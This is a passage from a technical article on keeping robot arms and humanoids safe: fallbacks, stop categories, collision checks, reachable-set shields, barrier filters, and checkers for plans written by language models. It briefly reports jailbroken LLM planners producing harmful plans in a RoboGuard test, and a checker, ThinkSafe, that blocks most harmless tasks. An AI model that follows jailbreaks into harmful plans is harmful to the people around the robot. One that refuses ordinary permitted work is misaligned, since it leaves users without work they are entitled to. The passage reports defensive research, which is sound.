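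The equation applies to any failure that someone can define, because nothing in it is specific to collisions. Engineers can easily recognise a spill, but they would find it very hard to write an equation for how one happens. Nakamura and colleagues therefore trained a world model to predict the consequences of actions and a classifier to recognise failures from images, and ran the backward calculation inside the world model.

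In one simulated task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. The researchers replayed a sequence in which both red blocks fell. The classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when the blocks were lying flat, while the backward calculation detected it at step 14, when they had just begun to tip. A monitor that reacts only to visible failure would have missed the last chance to act by 14 steps.

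The results on real hardware were more mixed. The team used the method to filter the actions of a policy that tended to lift an open bag of sweets by the wrong end. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, but about a quarter of the 15 filtered runs still had one. Nakamura and colleagues also note that any assurance is limited by the data used to train the world model and the classifier. When they trained a model of a simple car on data without right turns, it labelled failure as unavoidable in states where the only escape was a right turn. That mistake was overcautious, but a model trained without examples of slippery handles could just as well label an unsafe state as safe.

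If a mug slips from the gripper 30 centimetres above the bench, it lands in a quarter of a second, and the control system takes 0.1 seconds to react. Unless the arm can catch a falling mug, it is too late to prevent the fall once the mug slips, so the time to test the grip is before the arm lifts the mug.

### Testing whether a fallback will remain

A check that comes after the point of no return can only reduce the harm, for example by slowing the arm before it hits. To prevent the harm, the check has to reject the action that would take the robot past that point. This seems to require the software to identify every state from which harm can no longer be avoided, but LaValle writes that there is no practical way to determine accurately whether a state is one.

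*Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024), which deals with aircraft that cannot stop in mid-air, uses the rule that a state is not an inevitable collision state if at least one feasible path avoids collision. To show that a robot is still safe, the software needs to find only one such path. Engineers can prepare it in advance as a fallback, a manoeuvre that brings the robot from its present state to a safe one. For our arm, the fallback could be a smooth stop over an empty part of the bench.

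A check of an action chunk has to cover the fallback as well as the chunk itself. Suppose the hand rests 35 centimetres ahead, and the policy proposes 0.3 seconds of movement at 1 metre per second. The mug travels 30 centimetres and touches nothing, so a check that examines only the chunk will pass it. But at the end of the chunk, the arm is 5 centimetres from the hand and still moving at full speed. With the stop included, the movement needs 50 centimetres of clear space instead of 30, or about 60 if the water is to stay in the mug. If the software finds no fallback at the end of the chunk, it rejects the chunk, and the arm carries out the last fallback that passed.

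The check also takes time, and the arm moves 10 centimetres for every 0.1 seconds of computing. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models and systems for robots, points out that a robot needs a safe way to wait if a delay exceeds the remaining safety margin. An arm can wait safely by standing still while the software checks its next movement, unless it is holding something over a flame.

The main drawback of this approach is false alarms. If the prepared stop fails the test, the arm might still have been able to lift the mug out of the way, so the check may block a safe movement. Preparing a second fallback makes false alarms less common but takes more computing time.

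### Robots that cannot simply be switched off

The simplest fallback for many machines is to cut the power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066, the source of the contact limits, as assuming a "fail-passive" safe state, in which the robot is safe without power. But some arms and nearly all robots that balance on two legs are not safe without power.

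The standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three ways of stopping, which *Physical AI* summarises:

| Category | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once and the machine stops uncontrolled |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then power goes off |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and power stays on |

Emergency stops generally have to use category 0 or 1, although the standard allows exceptions where keeping the power on prevents a further hazard. According to the survey, cutting power may release a load. For instance, an arm with a suction gripper may drop the mug when the pump stops. Category 2 would keep the mug in the gripper, but leaving the power on is a poor response to a fire in the robot's wiring.

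A walking humanoid falls over if it loses power. For a rough comparison, the top of a toppling rigid pole 1.75 metres tall hits the floor at about 7 metres per second, several times the speed at which our 10-kilogram arm may strike a free hand. A robot may also fall if its joints freeze in mid-stride. The humanoid installation in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* therefore responds to an emergency stop with a controlled standing halt and keeps the motors powered so that the robot can balance. The paper tentatively compares this to category 1 but leaves the classification open until someone has verified the robot's internal behaviour during the stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes a similar stop on an earlier humanoid, which keeps its motors powered until it can halt without falling.

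This makes the emergency stop depend on the motors, sensors and balancing software, any of which may be the part that has failed. Even if they all work, the stop may fail from some postures. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines a safe-stoppable envelope, the set of states from which a fixed fallback controller can reliably bring the robot to a stable end state, and trains a neural network to recognise when the robot is about to leave it. Since a person can press the button at any moment, the robot has to stay inside the envelope all the time.

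Agility Robotics has tried to get its robot into a recoverable posture early. In September 2026 it introduced Digit 5, a humanoid that can lift about 23 kilograms and is designed to work near people without barriers. Agility describes the robot as "avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" when it detects someone (Pearl, 2026, *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*). In the promotional video, the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*).

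This makes good engineering sense, although the press coverage treats it as cowering. A robot that is already low has less far to fall, and if it rests stably on its knees or seat, cutting the power may do little harm. But lowering a heavy body takes time and is itself a movement near a person, so the robot has to detect the person while it still has time and room to finish. The video shows the manoeuvre working once, which is little evidence of how often the detection fails. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) still rates humanoids with legs as less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar machines on wheels. According to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, an ISO group has been drafting a safety standard since July 2025 for robots that need active control to balance.

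### Would slow, light and soft robots solve the problem?

When the harm is a blow, stopping comes too late largely because the robot is too fast and too heavy. LaValle shows that the region of inevitable collision grows with the square of the speed and almost coincides with the obstacle when the robot is slow. At 0.1 metres per second, our arm stops within 1.1 centimetres. If it still traps a hand against the bench, the contact model from the previous section gives a peak force of 87 newtons, below the sustained limit of 140, so a slow arm carrying a folded towel hardly needs a check for collisions.

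Low speed also helps prevent a spill during braking. At 0.25 metres per second, the arm could brake at only 1 metre per second squared and still stop within 6 centimetres, and the water would settle just 4 millimetres higher at the wall. But a 1-metre carry then takes four seconds instead of one, so the hot water spends longer above the bench.

But low speed removes only the arm's own momentum. With 1 centimetre of space above the water, our mug spills when it leans by more than 14 degrees, however slowly the arm tilts it. A soft arm that gives way when someone bumps into it protects the person's ribs but may spill the water on them. A sharp tool can also injure someone at low speed, because its tip concentrates even a light push.

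When a robot handles chemicals, the speed of its arm may not matter. Wang and colleagues point out that even a minor spill in a laboratory can cause contamination or a safety risk. If a robot adds the wrong reagent to the last of a patient's blood sample, the mistake cannot be undone once the drop leaves the pipette, and a slower arm only delays that moment.

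## Checking a movement before the arm makes it

Software can use the shape of the arm, the layout of the bench and the strength of the brakes to calculate where a proposed movement will lead. The simplest checks look for collisions along the way. Stricter ones also confirm that the arm could still stop at the end of the movement, even if a person reached in. Other methods correct a dangerous movement instead of blocking it.

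### Collision checking in laboratories

To check for collisions, software represents each link of the arm and each nearby object as a simple solid, such as a box or a capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends). It uses the joint angles to calculate where every link will be at a series of moments, and rejects the movement if a link overlaps an object or another link.

Chemists have tried this in self-driving laboratories, where scripts run experiments with robot arms and automated instruments. The scripts change constantly, and a single wrong coordinate can drive an arm into an expensive device. Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues (2024), in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*, describe a tool that intercepts every command before it reaches the equipment:

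1. RABIT compares the command with rules about the state of the laboratory. For example, an arm must not enter a device whose door is closed.
2. If the command moves an arm, RABIT simulates the trajectory among boxes that represent the instruments.
3. If the command fails either test, RABIT stops the experiment and alerts the user.
4. Otherwise it sends the command, reads the state of all devices afterwards, and stops if that state differs from the expected one.

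To test RABIT, a colleague played a careless programmer and put 16 bugs into scripts for a mock laboratory with cheap arms and toy or cardboard instruments. RABIT caught 8 of them at first, 12 after the team revised it, and 13 with the simulator added. It raised no false alarms. The later scores come from the same bugs that prompted the revisions, so they probably overstate how well the tool works, and Wattoo and colleagues warn against reading them as a detection rate for real laboratories.

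In an early miss directly relevant to our mug, RABIT accounted for the dimensions of the arm but not for the glass vial in its gripper, which hit the platform and broke. The team fixed this by counting a carried object as part of the arm. In another miss, the arm failed to pick up its vial and carried on without it. The team could not fix this because the gripper had no pressure sensor and no camera was pointed at it. Stopping the experiment can also be the wrong response, because someone may bump into an arm that halts while holding a volatile substance.

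The rule checks added about 0.03 seconds to each command, and the simulation added about 2 seconds, mostly because of its graphical interface. A 2-second delay is acceptable for a script but too long for a policy that issues action chunks.

Newer laboratory software still relies on rules like RABIT's. *La Agente Óptima* (2026), a paper on laboratories run by AI agents, describes a system that will not start any chemistry until a technician has completed the set-up, and will not use a robot that has no vials. Neither rule involves collision geometry.

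A check that tests the arm only at separate moments can miss a collision between them. If software tests our arm every 0.05 seconds, the tested positions are 5 centimetres apart, and the arm could hit a glass pipette between two of them without the check detecting it. *LARC* (2026) avoids this by calculating bounds on where every link can be throughout an interval of time. It first tests the whole trajectory as one interval and splits it only where the result is inconclusive. If an interval is still inconclusive at the finest split, LARC does not certify the trajectory. A certified trajectory provably keeps every link at least the required distance from static obstacles at every instant.

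Such a proof depends on an accurate list of obstacles. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) examined programs written for ROS, a widely used open-source framework for robots, and found nine bugs in collision detection. In one of them, an obstacle's geometry never reached the scene that the planner used for its checks, so the robot could run into the obstacle even if a movement was proven free of collisions in that scene.

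### Fail-safe verification

As the previous section showed, a check also has to confirm that the robot will still have a fallback at the end of the movement. Near people, this requires calculating both where the arm could be and where the person could be.

Engineers call the result of such a calculation a reachable set. It contains every state a system could be in at a given time, based on its starting point and its limits. The exact set is usually impossible to compute, so software uses a slightly larger one that certainly contains it. If a camera locates a hand to within 2 centimetres, and the hand moves at no more than 1.6 metres per second, then after 0.3 seconds the hand must be within 50 centimetres of its measured position.

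In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022), Thumm and Althoff used reachable sets to protect people from an arm whose policy learns by trial and error. Engineers often call a program of this kind a shield. Theirs repeats these steps in every control cycle:

1. Take the next short step of the movement that the policy proposes.
2. Append a braking manoeuvre that brings the arm to rest along the same path.
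3. Compute the space that the arm could occupy during the step and the braking, and the space that the person could occupy in the same time.
4. If the two spaces never overlap, execute the step and store the braking manoeuvre as the new fallback.
5. If they overlap, carry out the fallback stored at the last successful check.

Suppose each step of our arm lasts 0.1 seconds. At 1 metre per second, the mug travels 10 centimetres during the step and another 10 while the arm brakes. The step and the braking together take 0.3 seconds, in which a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second can cover 48 centimetres. Ignoring the camera's error, the arm may continue at full speed only if the hand is more than 68 centimetres away. At 0.25 metres per second, the required distance falls to 27 centimetres, so a slow arm can work much closer to people.

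The full mug makes this harder. To keep the water in, the arm has to brake at about 2.5 metres per second squared, and the whole manoeuvre takes 0.5 seconds. In that time the mug travels 30 centimetres and the person's hand can travel up to 80, so the arm would need 1.1 metres of clearance, which it will rarely have while someone is sitting at the bench.

### Why safety carries over from one step to the next

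The shield checks only a fraction of a second at a time, but its guarantee has no time limit. The proof, by induction, shows that the arm has a verified fallback at the start of the first control cycle, and that if it has one at the start of any cycle, it also has one at the start of the next. A verified fallback brings the arm to rest before the arm could touch the person, wherever the person moves in the meantime.

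At the start the arm is standing still, so its fallback is to stay there. Now assume that the arm has a verified fallback at some later cycle. If the new check succeeds, the arm executes the step and arrives exactly where the newly verified braking manoeuvre begins. If the check fails, the arm begins the old fallback, and the rest of it is still verified. Either way, the arm has a verified fallback at the next cycle.

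The shield's verification of the old fallback still holds after the person moves, because the calculation included every place they could reach before the arm stopped. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends this argument from arms to other robots.

The guarantee is passive motion safety, which Fraichard proposed. It means the arm will be at rest if it touches someone, but our mug could still scald them.

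### Testing the shield on learned policies

The early shields accepted one target position at a time and planned for the arm to stop there. This suits a policy that issues single actions, but current policies issue chunks of several actions. Stopping at every point of a chunk would make the arm very slow, and skipping points would lose fine control. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) instead fit a smooth trajectory through all the points of the chunk that the robot will execute. Their shield checks that trajectory up to 1,000 times per second and can slow or stop the arm along it. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing the arm does not give it unfamiliar inputs.

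They tested the shield on a real arm in three tasks: sorting blocks while a person took other blocks from the same table, taking blocks from a moving hand, and putting a fork into the mouth of a printed face. They ran each policy 30 times on each task. On average, the policies succeeded in 79% of runs without the shield and 80% with it. Without the shield, every run broke the safety limits at some point and the arm was outside them 56% of the time, while with the shield the arm always stayed within them. Being outside the limits means that a harmful contact was possible, so the 56% is not a collision rate. One check took 0.20 milliseconds on average.

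The simulated tests show a drop in success that isn't visible in these averages. The policy succeeded in 91% of runs with its usual controller, but in only 70% once the software converted its commands into smooth joint trajectories, even with the shield switched off. Römer and colleagues suspect that small inaccuracies in the conversion caused the drop. Switching on the no-contact shield lowered success by just one more percentage point, so the shield itself may do less harm to performance than the conversion it needs. Treating each action separately was worse still, with 41% success.

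### A shield that permits light contact

An arm that may never touch a person while it is moving has to stop often when the two share a table. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets the arm touch people if the contact would be gentle enough. Where the arm's reachable set overlaps the person's, the shield checks whether the arm could clamp a body part against the table or between two of its own links. It then compares the arm's kinetic energy with a limit for that kind of contact.

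The software can rule out clamping if the gap between the link and the surface is wider than the body part, or if every point of the link is moving away from the surface. Ruling out clamping matters most for sharp tools. For a hand and an edge-shaped tool, the kinetic energy limit is 0.375 joules if the hand can move away and 0.02 joules if it cannot. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms could move at up to 0.27 metres per second in the first case and 0.06 in the second.

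To measure what the shield costs, the team recorded six people doing five tasks at a table, such as stacking blocks and assembling parts. They replayed the recordings against a simulated arm on a fixed route and measured how much of the route it completed, compared with an arm that never slowed down. These are the results for a blunt tool:

| Safety method | Share of route completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
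| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Shield that permits no moving contact | 59.2% |
| Shield that treats every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| Shield that distinguishes clamping from free contact | 92.6% |

The robot was switched off during the recordings, and people may move differently beside a running one. But a test with a live arm gave similar figures, 93.7% for the new shield and 55.9% for the one that allows no contact while the arm is moving. The team also measured clamping force 100 times, using four tool shapes and five simulated body parts, and no measurement exceeded its limit. The full check took 0.41 milliseconds on average.

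Someone who swings a hand into the arm may receive a harder blow than the limit allows, because the limits are based on the assumption that the person does not actively move into a harmful contact. The permission to touch is also of little use for our mug, since limits on contact do not cover hot liquid.

### Control barrier functions

A shield of this kind executes the policy's step or brakes. Another family of methods changes the step just enough to make it safe. They rely on a control barrier function, *h*, which measures how far the robot is from the edge of the safe region. It is positive inside the region and zero at the edge. For our arm, *h* could be the distance from the mug to a point 5 centimetres short of the hand. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

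d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, and when it reaches zero it may not shrink at all. If the condition always holds, *h* stays at or above *h*(0)e^(−α*t*), where *h*(0) is the margin at the start, so it never becomes negative.

If the mug approaches a resting hand at speed *v*, then d*h*/d*t* is −*v*, and the condition becomes *v* ≤ α*h*. The table gives the resulting speed limits in metres per second for two values of α.

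| Margin *h* | Limit with α = 2 per second | Limit with α = 10 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 60 cm | 1.2 | 6 |
| 40 cm | 0.8 | 4 |
| 20 cm | 0.4 | 2 |
| 5 cm | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Our policy commands a speed of 1 metre per second. The filter starts to slow the arm when the margin falls to 50 centimetres if α = 2, or to 10 centimetres if α = 10.

Both settings are safe in the calculation, but α = 10 would fail on our arm. The calculation assumes that the arm can reach any permitted speed instantly. To stay within the limit, the arm has to brake at α*v*. At 1 metre per second, that is 2 metres per second squared with the lower setting and 10 with the higher one. Our arm can brake at only 5, and it needs 0.1 seconds to react. When the filter with α = 10 first intervenes, the mug is 15 centimetres from the hand, which is too close for the arm to stop in time. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*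 (2026) criticises work that overlooks this problem. The proof assumes the safety it was meant to establish unless the designer has verified that, everywhere in the supposed safe region, the motors can produce at least one permitted action.

In two or three dimensions, the filter searches for the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed. Suppose the margin is 20 centimetres, α is 2, and the policy proposes moving at 0.7 metres per second towards the hand and 0.7 sideways. The filter reduces the speed towards the hand to 0.4 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the arm veers around the hand. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) calls such filters computationally fast and minimally invasive. A mug the arm is carrying can still spill, because a sudden change of direction is an acceleration.

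### How well barrier filters work

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) attached a barrier filter to π0.5, an earlier relative of π0.7. A vision-language model identifies the most critical obstacle, a depth camera locates it, and software encloses the obstacle and the gripper in ellipsoids. The function *h* measures the gap between the ellipsoids. In 1,600 simulated runs with obstacles in or near the arm's way, the filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, because the unfiltered arm often knocked things over and then could not finish. The calculation took 0.356 milliseconds per step.

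Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not collide with the obstacle, provided that the ellipsoids completely enclose both. They attribute the remaining collisions mainly to the vision system, which sometimes picked the wrong obstacle, got its position wrong or underestimated its size. In other cases the forearm, which the filter did not guard, hit something.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a successor that extends the protection to the wrist and forearm and follows obstacles as they move. The paper reports that collisions fell from 65.6% to 27.3% of simulated runs, while task success barely changed. A run counted as a collision if the obstacle shifted by more than a millimetre. The filter took at most 2.2 milliseconds in 99% of steps. On a small real arm, contact occurred in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without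 it.

Better vision would prevent only some of the remaining collisions. In one simulated condition, perfect knowledge of the obstacle's shape and motion lowered the collision rate only from 22.4% to 18.4%. Agarwal names several other ways the working system departs from the theory. The filter acts in steps of about 50 milliseconds, it only approximates how the links move, and its condition contains no term for the obstacle's speed. If no permitted action exists, the software executes the policy's original action. A stored fallback would be a much better default, because the original action is least trustworthy then.

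The missing speed term may not matter much for obstacles moving at 5 centimetres per second, as in this test, but it would matter for people. If a hand may approach at 1.6 metres per second, our one-dimensional condition becomes *v* ≤ α*h* − 1.6. With α = 2, the arm may travel at full speed only when the margin is at least 1.3 metres, and it has to back away when the margin is below 0.8 metres.

The studies disagree about how barrier filters affect task success. Hu and colleagues saw an improvement. Römer and colleagues had an arm sort blocks beside a person, and it succeeded in 43% of runs with a barrier filter, compared with 80% with their own shield. In their simulations, the figures were 4% and 69%. They explain that the filter pushed the arm into positions absent from the policy's training data, from which the policy often could not recover. The obstacles in Hu's test stood still, which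 probably accounts for much of the difference between the studies. Römer's team may also have tuned its own shield better than the barrier filter. Still, an arm that stays on its path and waits plausibly does better when the obstacle is a person who will soon move away.

Waiting does not help if the obstacle is fixed, such as a shelf. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary collision checks from a simulator to map a safe region around the arm's current joint angles, then shortens any movement that might leave it. The simulator tests 1,024 random positions at a time and trims the region until a statistical test supports the claim that at most 2% of it is in collision. If the test fails, the arm moves towards the middle of the region instead of stopping.

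In simulation, the arm had to move a can between cluttered bins. Without protection, it was in collision 31.3% of the time and completed 73.3% of runs. X-Safe cut the collision time to 0.04%. With it, the arm completed 66.4% of runs, compared with 53.2% for RAIL, an earlier filter based on reachable sets. When the team replaced X-Safe's retreat with a plain stop, success fell to 44% because the arm got stuck beside obstacles.

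On a real arm with an obstacle in its way, all 25 unprotected runs hit something and none of the 25 protected runs did. The protected runs took almost twice as long, and with so few runs, their true collision rate could still be about 11%. Beaudin and colleagues add that moving people and spilled liquids would need new tests of what counts as a violation.

### When the model is wrong

All these guarantees hold only within their models. If a hand is hidden behind the arm, for example, the check treats that space as empty. In one of Agarwal's conditions, the vision-language model gave a plausible but wrong name in six of 624 runs, and the filter protected the wrong object.

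The assumed speed of the person can also be too low. Suppose the hand is just over 68 centimetres from our mug when a check succeeds, and the startled person thrusts the hand forward at 2.5 metres per second instead of the assumed 1.6. The arm finishes its step and starts to brake, but the hand meets the mug after about 0.2 seconds, while the mug is still moving at 0.5 metres per second. Designers could assume 2.5 metres per second, but then the arm would need 95 centimetres of clearance instead of 68 and would stop more often.

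The load is easy to overlook because a check of positions does not include it. *LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that includes it. A language model writes the constraints on a valid movement, including friction and joint limits, in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can verify. Uncertain quantities are entered as ranges, such as 0.32 to 0.40 kilograms for a cup's mass. The software then tests whether a proposed movement satisfies every constraint for all values in those ranges.

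One constraint is that the gripper must hold the weight, 2μ*N* ≥ *mg*, where μ is the coefficient of friction, *N* is the force each finger applies and *mg* is the weight. With μ = 0.3 and *N* = 8 newtons, the gripper can hold 0.49 kilograms. It would hold an empty 0.35-kilogram mug but drop the same mug with 0.3 kilograms of water in it. In an experiment with a glass cup, grasps at the rim, the handle and the side were all valid while the cup was empty. When water doubled the assumed mass, only the side grasp was still valid. If the software mistakes a full cup for an empty one, it may certify a grasp that lets the cup slip.

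Fan and colleagues also used the check to judge 30 recorded movements, half of them successful, before a real arm carried them out. The check predicted all 30 outcomes correctly, while GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, got 2 right. The test covered only three simple tasks with balls, and 2 of the system's own 15 runs in those tasks failed.

The certificate covers only the constraints that someone has written down, and these may not include the temperature of the water. It does not establish that the true mass is within the stated range, that the arm follows its commands, or that the constraints hold between the tested points. Kim and colleagues list weak formal support for long, contact-heavy tasks as one of the field's persistent gaps, and carrying and pouring are tasks of this kind.

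## Checking a plan for dangers that geometry does not show

Suppose someone asks a robot to clean a stained sink, and it pours in bleach and then an acidic limescale remover. The arm hits nothing, keeps to its speed limit and could stop in time at any moment, but the mixture gives off chlorine gas. The collision checks and shields in the previous section would allow both movements because they don't check what is in the bottles.

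Dangers that geometry does not show come from the surroundings or from the order of the steps. Switching on a microwave to heat a bowl of soup is harmless unless someone has left foil on the bowl, which can start a fire. Turning on a stove is usually fine as long as a later step turns it off. George Pappas, an engineer who studies robot safety, told Penn Engineering that a robot must recognise when a reasonable request becomes dangerous "because of what's in the room".

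Software usually checks the written plan for these dangers, because a step such as "pour the bleach into the sink" names the substance, but a list of joint angles does not.

### Turning written rules into formal constraints

The rule "Do not harm anyone" is too vague for software to test directly. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which uses a language model to translate such rules into precise constraints for the robot's current surroundings. RoboGuard then uses ordinary logic to check the plan against those constraints.

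The designer supplies the rules and a list of the commands the robot can carry out. While the robot works, RoboGuard also receives a map of the places it can reach, the routes between them and the objects at each. The language model takes the rules one at a time, reasons in writing about what each implies for this map, and writes the result in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. For our mug, one constraint might be

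G( pick(mug) → ( ¬go(bench) U place(mug) ) ).

G means "always", the arrow means "if … then", ¬ means "not" and U means "until". Whenever the arm picks up the mug, it must stay out of the occupied part of the bench until it has put the mug down. A plan to pick up the mug, cross the bench and place the mug on the table breaks this constraint at the second step, while a plan that goes behind the bench satisfies it. If a plan fails, RoboGuard overrides it with behaviour that meets the constraints.

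Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the robot's final plan always satisfies the constraints, whatever the planner proposed. They do not prove that the constraints are the right ones. If the map does not record that the water is near boiling, nothing in it will lead the language model to write the constraint above, and the dangerous plan will pass the logical check.

They tested RoboGuard on a wheeled robot, with GPT-4o as both the planner and the model that writes the constraints. The tests covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto someone, with ten wordings of each in three simulated environments. The most effective method of wording instructions to get past the planner's built-in refusals led to harmful plans in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. On a real robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful behaviours.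 It also let through all ten harmless tasks, but ten is too few to rule out occasional false alarms.

When the team made the model write its constraints without written reasoning, the share of harmful plans that got through in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. The remaining failures came from missing or wrong constraints, for instance when the model had to realise that a hammer can also be a weapon.

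*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models translate household safety rules from plain English into logic, counting a formula as right if it was logically equivalent to the correct one. DeepSeek V3.1 got 84.5% right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 82.1%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 66.0% and GPT-5 51.4%. All four got at least 94.9% right on rules about order, such as turning the stove off at some point after turning it on. They did much worse on rules about what must never be the case, such as having kitchen paper near an oven that is on. GPT-5 translated only 36.7% of those correctly. Not all these errors are dangerous, because a formula that is stricter than the rule also counts as wrong. But a correct formula can also be too weak, as when "the stove must eventually go off" allows the stove to stay on for six hours.

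A safe plan can also become unsafe when the robot carries it out. When Zhan and colleagues included the formulas in the instructions, 74–97% of these four models' plans were safe, but only 6–15% of runs in a more detailed simulation broke no rule. The two tests used different tasks, and the second set deliberately focused on physical hazards, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret. Some of the violations would be hard to find in any list of steps. In one, a lit candle ended up close to toilet paper, which a step like "put down the candle" would not reveal.

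### One task in RoboSafe, checked forwards and backwards

Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *RoboSafe*, describe a checker that writes its tests as short pieces of Python code. It looks forward to judge whether the next action is dangerous in the present surroundings, and back over recent actions to find anything left undone. One of their test instructions is to turn on the stove, then pick up a knife and slice an apple. With some invented details about the kitchen, the check works like this:

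1. **Before the task starts**, the checking model reads the instruction and looks for actions that will need a follow-up. It records an obligation: after "turn on the stove", the action "turn off the stove" must follow within two steps.
2. **The robot proposes turning on the stove.** The checker looks forward. It lists the objects in the camera image with their state and material, and retrieves the three most relevant cases from a memory of safe and dangerous situations. Guided by these, it writes a test, such as whether anything flammable is touching the burner. If there were a plastic chopping board on the burner, the test would come out true and RoboSafe would block the action. Here there is only a steel pan, so the stove goes on.
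3. **The robot proposes picking up the knife.** The forward check finds nobody within reach. Looking back, the checker sees that the stove is on but that there is still one step left in which to turn it off. The robot picks up the knife.
4. **The robot proposes slicing the apple.** This would be the second step since the stove went on, and the log contains no "turn off the stove". RoboSafe inserts that action into the plan, and the robot then returns to the apple.

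RoboSafe has two other kinds of rule about order. A prerequisite requires one action before another, such as taking a fork out of the microwave before switching it on. An adjacency rule requires a response immediately after the action that calls for it.

The obligation limits how many steps a stove can stay on, but the risk of overheating depends on how many minutes it stays on. Picking up a knife may take the robot three seconds and slicing an apple a minute, yet each counts as one step. A two-step limit would also be too short for cooking soup. Because the check runs before each new action, it might miss a stove that the robot turns on in the last step of a task.

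Wang and colleagues tested RoboSafe in a simulated household with three robot agent designs. GPT-4o planned the actions in all three, and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked them. The table gives averages over the three designs, with two of the rival methods for comparison. AgentSpec uses fixed rules that people wrote in advance, and ThinkSafe asks a model to judge each action.

| Checker | Hazardous instructions carried out | Harmless tasks completed |
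|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% |
| AgentSpec | 66.2% | 91.2% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.6% | 24.1% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% |

ThinkSafe blocks nearly as many hazards as RoboSafe, but it stops the robot from doing most of its work. With RoboSafe, the robot fails about one in thirteen of the harmless tasks it would otherwise complete. That loss is worth accepting if it prevents the robot from pouring water over a laptop, which was one of the test instructions, but it would be annoying in a kitchen where nearly every request is harmless.

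Delayed hazards are much harder to catch. On long tasks with rules about order and timing, the agents wrote a safe plan 10.0% of the time without a checker and 36.7% of the time with RoboSafe, which looks back over past steps. With ThinkSafe, they did so only 6.0% of the time, apparently because it blocked harmless steps that the task needed. These tasks were difficult even apart from safety, so a failure does not always mean that the plan was dangerous.

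The researchers started RoboSafe's memory with eight examples from the training part of the same benchmark, so it may do less well in an unfamiliar building. They report that checking and executing an action took 0.15 seconds, compared with 0.13 without a checker. The 0.15 seconds may leave out the time the model needs to write the code. The evidence from a real arm is two demonstrations, in which RoboSafe stopped the arm before it could swing a knife or drop a wooden block on a figure lying below.

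### Adding knowledge from outside the model

A language model may have learned that water damages electronics but not use that fact when choosing where to put a vase. *SAFEMIND* (2025) presents SafeMindAgent, which looks up written warnings and applies them at three stages. When an instruction arrives, the software retrieves relevant warnings, such as one about water causing short circuits near electronic devices, and gives them to the planner. A second module then compares the plan with the camera image and looks for warnings that apply to the two together. "Turn on the microwave" passes if the microwave is empty but not if there is a cat inside. A third module checks the individual actions and sends any error back to the stage that caused it.

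The team tested SafeMindAgent on a benchmark of 5,558 instruction-image pairs, with GPT-4o as the underlying model. SafeMindAgent avoided safety violations in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.4% for ReAct, the safest of five existing designs. It also completed more tasks than ReAct, 93.8% against 87.1%. The safety gap was largest when the instruction was harmless but the scene was not. SafeMindAgent stayed safe in 72.8% of those cases, and did so while finishing the task in 59.8%. ReAct's figures were 42.2% and 20.2%, so it failed to finish the task in about half the cases where it avoided the danger.

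Some of this gain is probably due to the warnings coming from the same benchmark as the test. The team derived 300 of the warnings from 300 benchmark tasks and tested the agent on the remaining tasks, so the warnings matched the test better than any list is likely to match a real kitchen. The agents did worst on rules with a time limit, which the paper attributes to mistakes in counting steps. RoboSafe uses Python to count them, which seems the better choice.

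For specialised work, the knowledge may have to come from the workplace. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, concludes that general common sense is not enough for such work and that developers need to add domain knowledge. A chemistry laboratory, for example, usually has a list of reagents that must not be mixed, and software could check each pouring step against it.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planner*, drew their safety knowledge from simulation, running a robot's basic skills, such as picking up an object, in many randomly arranged scenes and counting the collisions. They trained a neural network to predict that count from images for each combination of skill and object. Before every step, the software turns the predictions into a ranking in plain English, for example that picking up the bowl is safest and picking up the apple is second safest.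 The planner, GPT-4V, can then decide to have the robot move the bowl out of the way before reaching for the apple.

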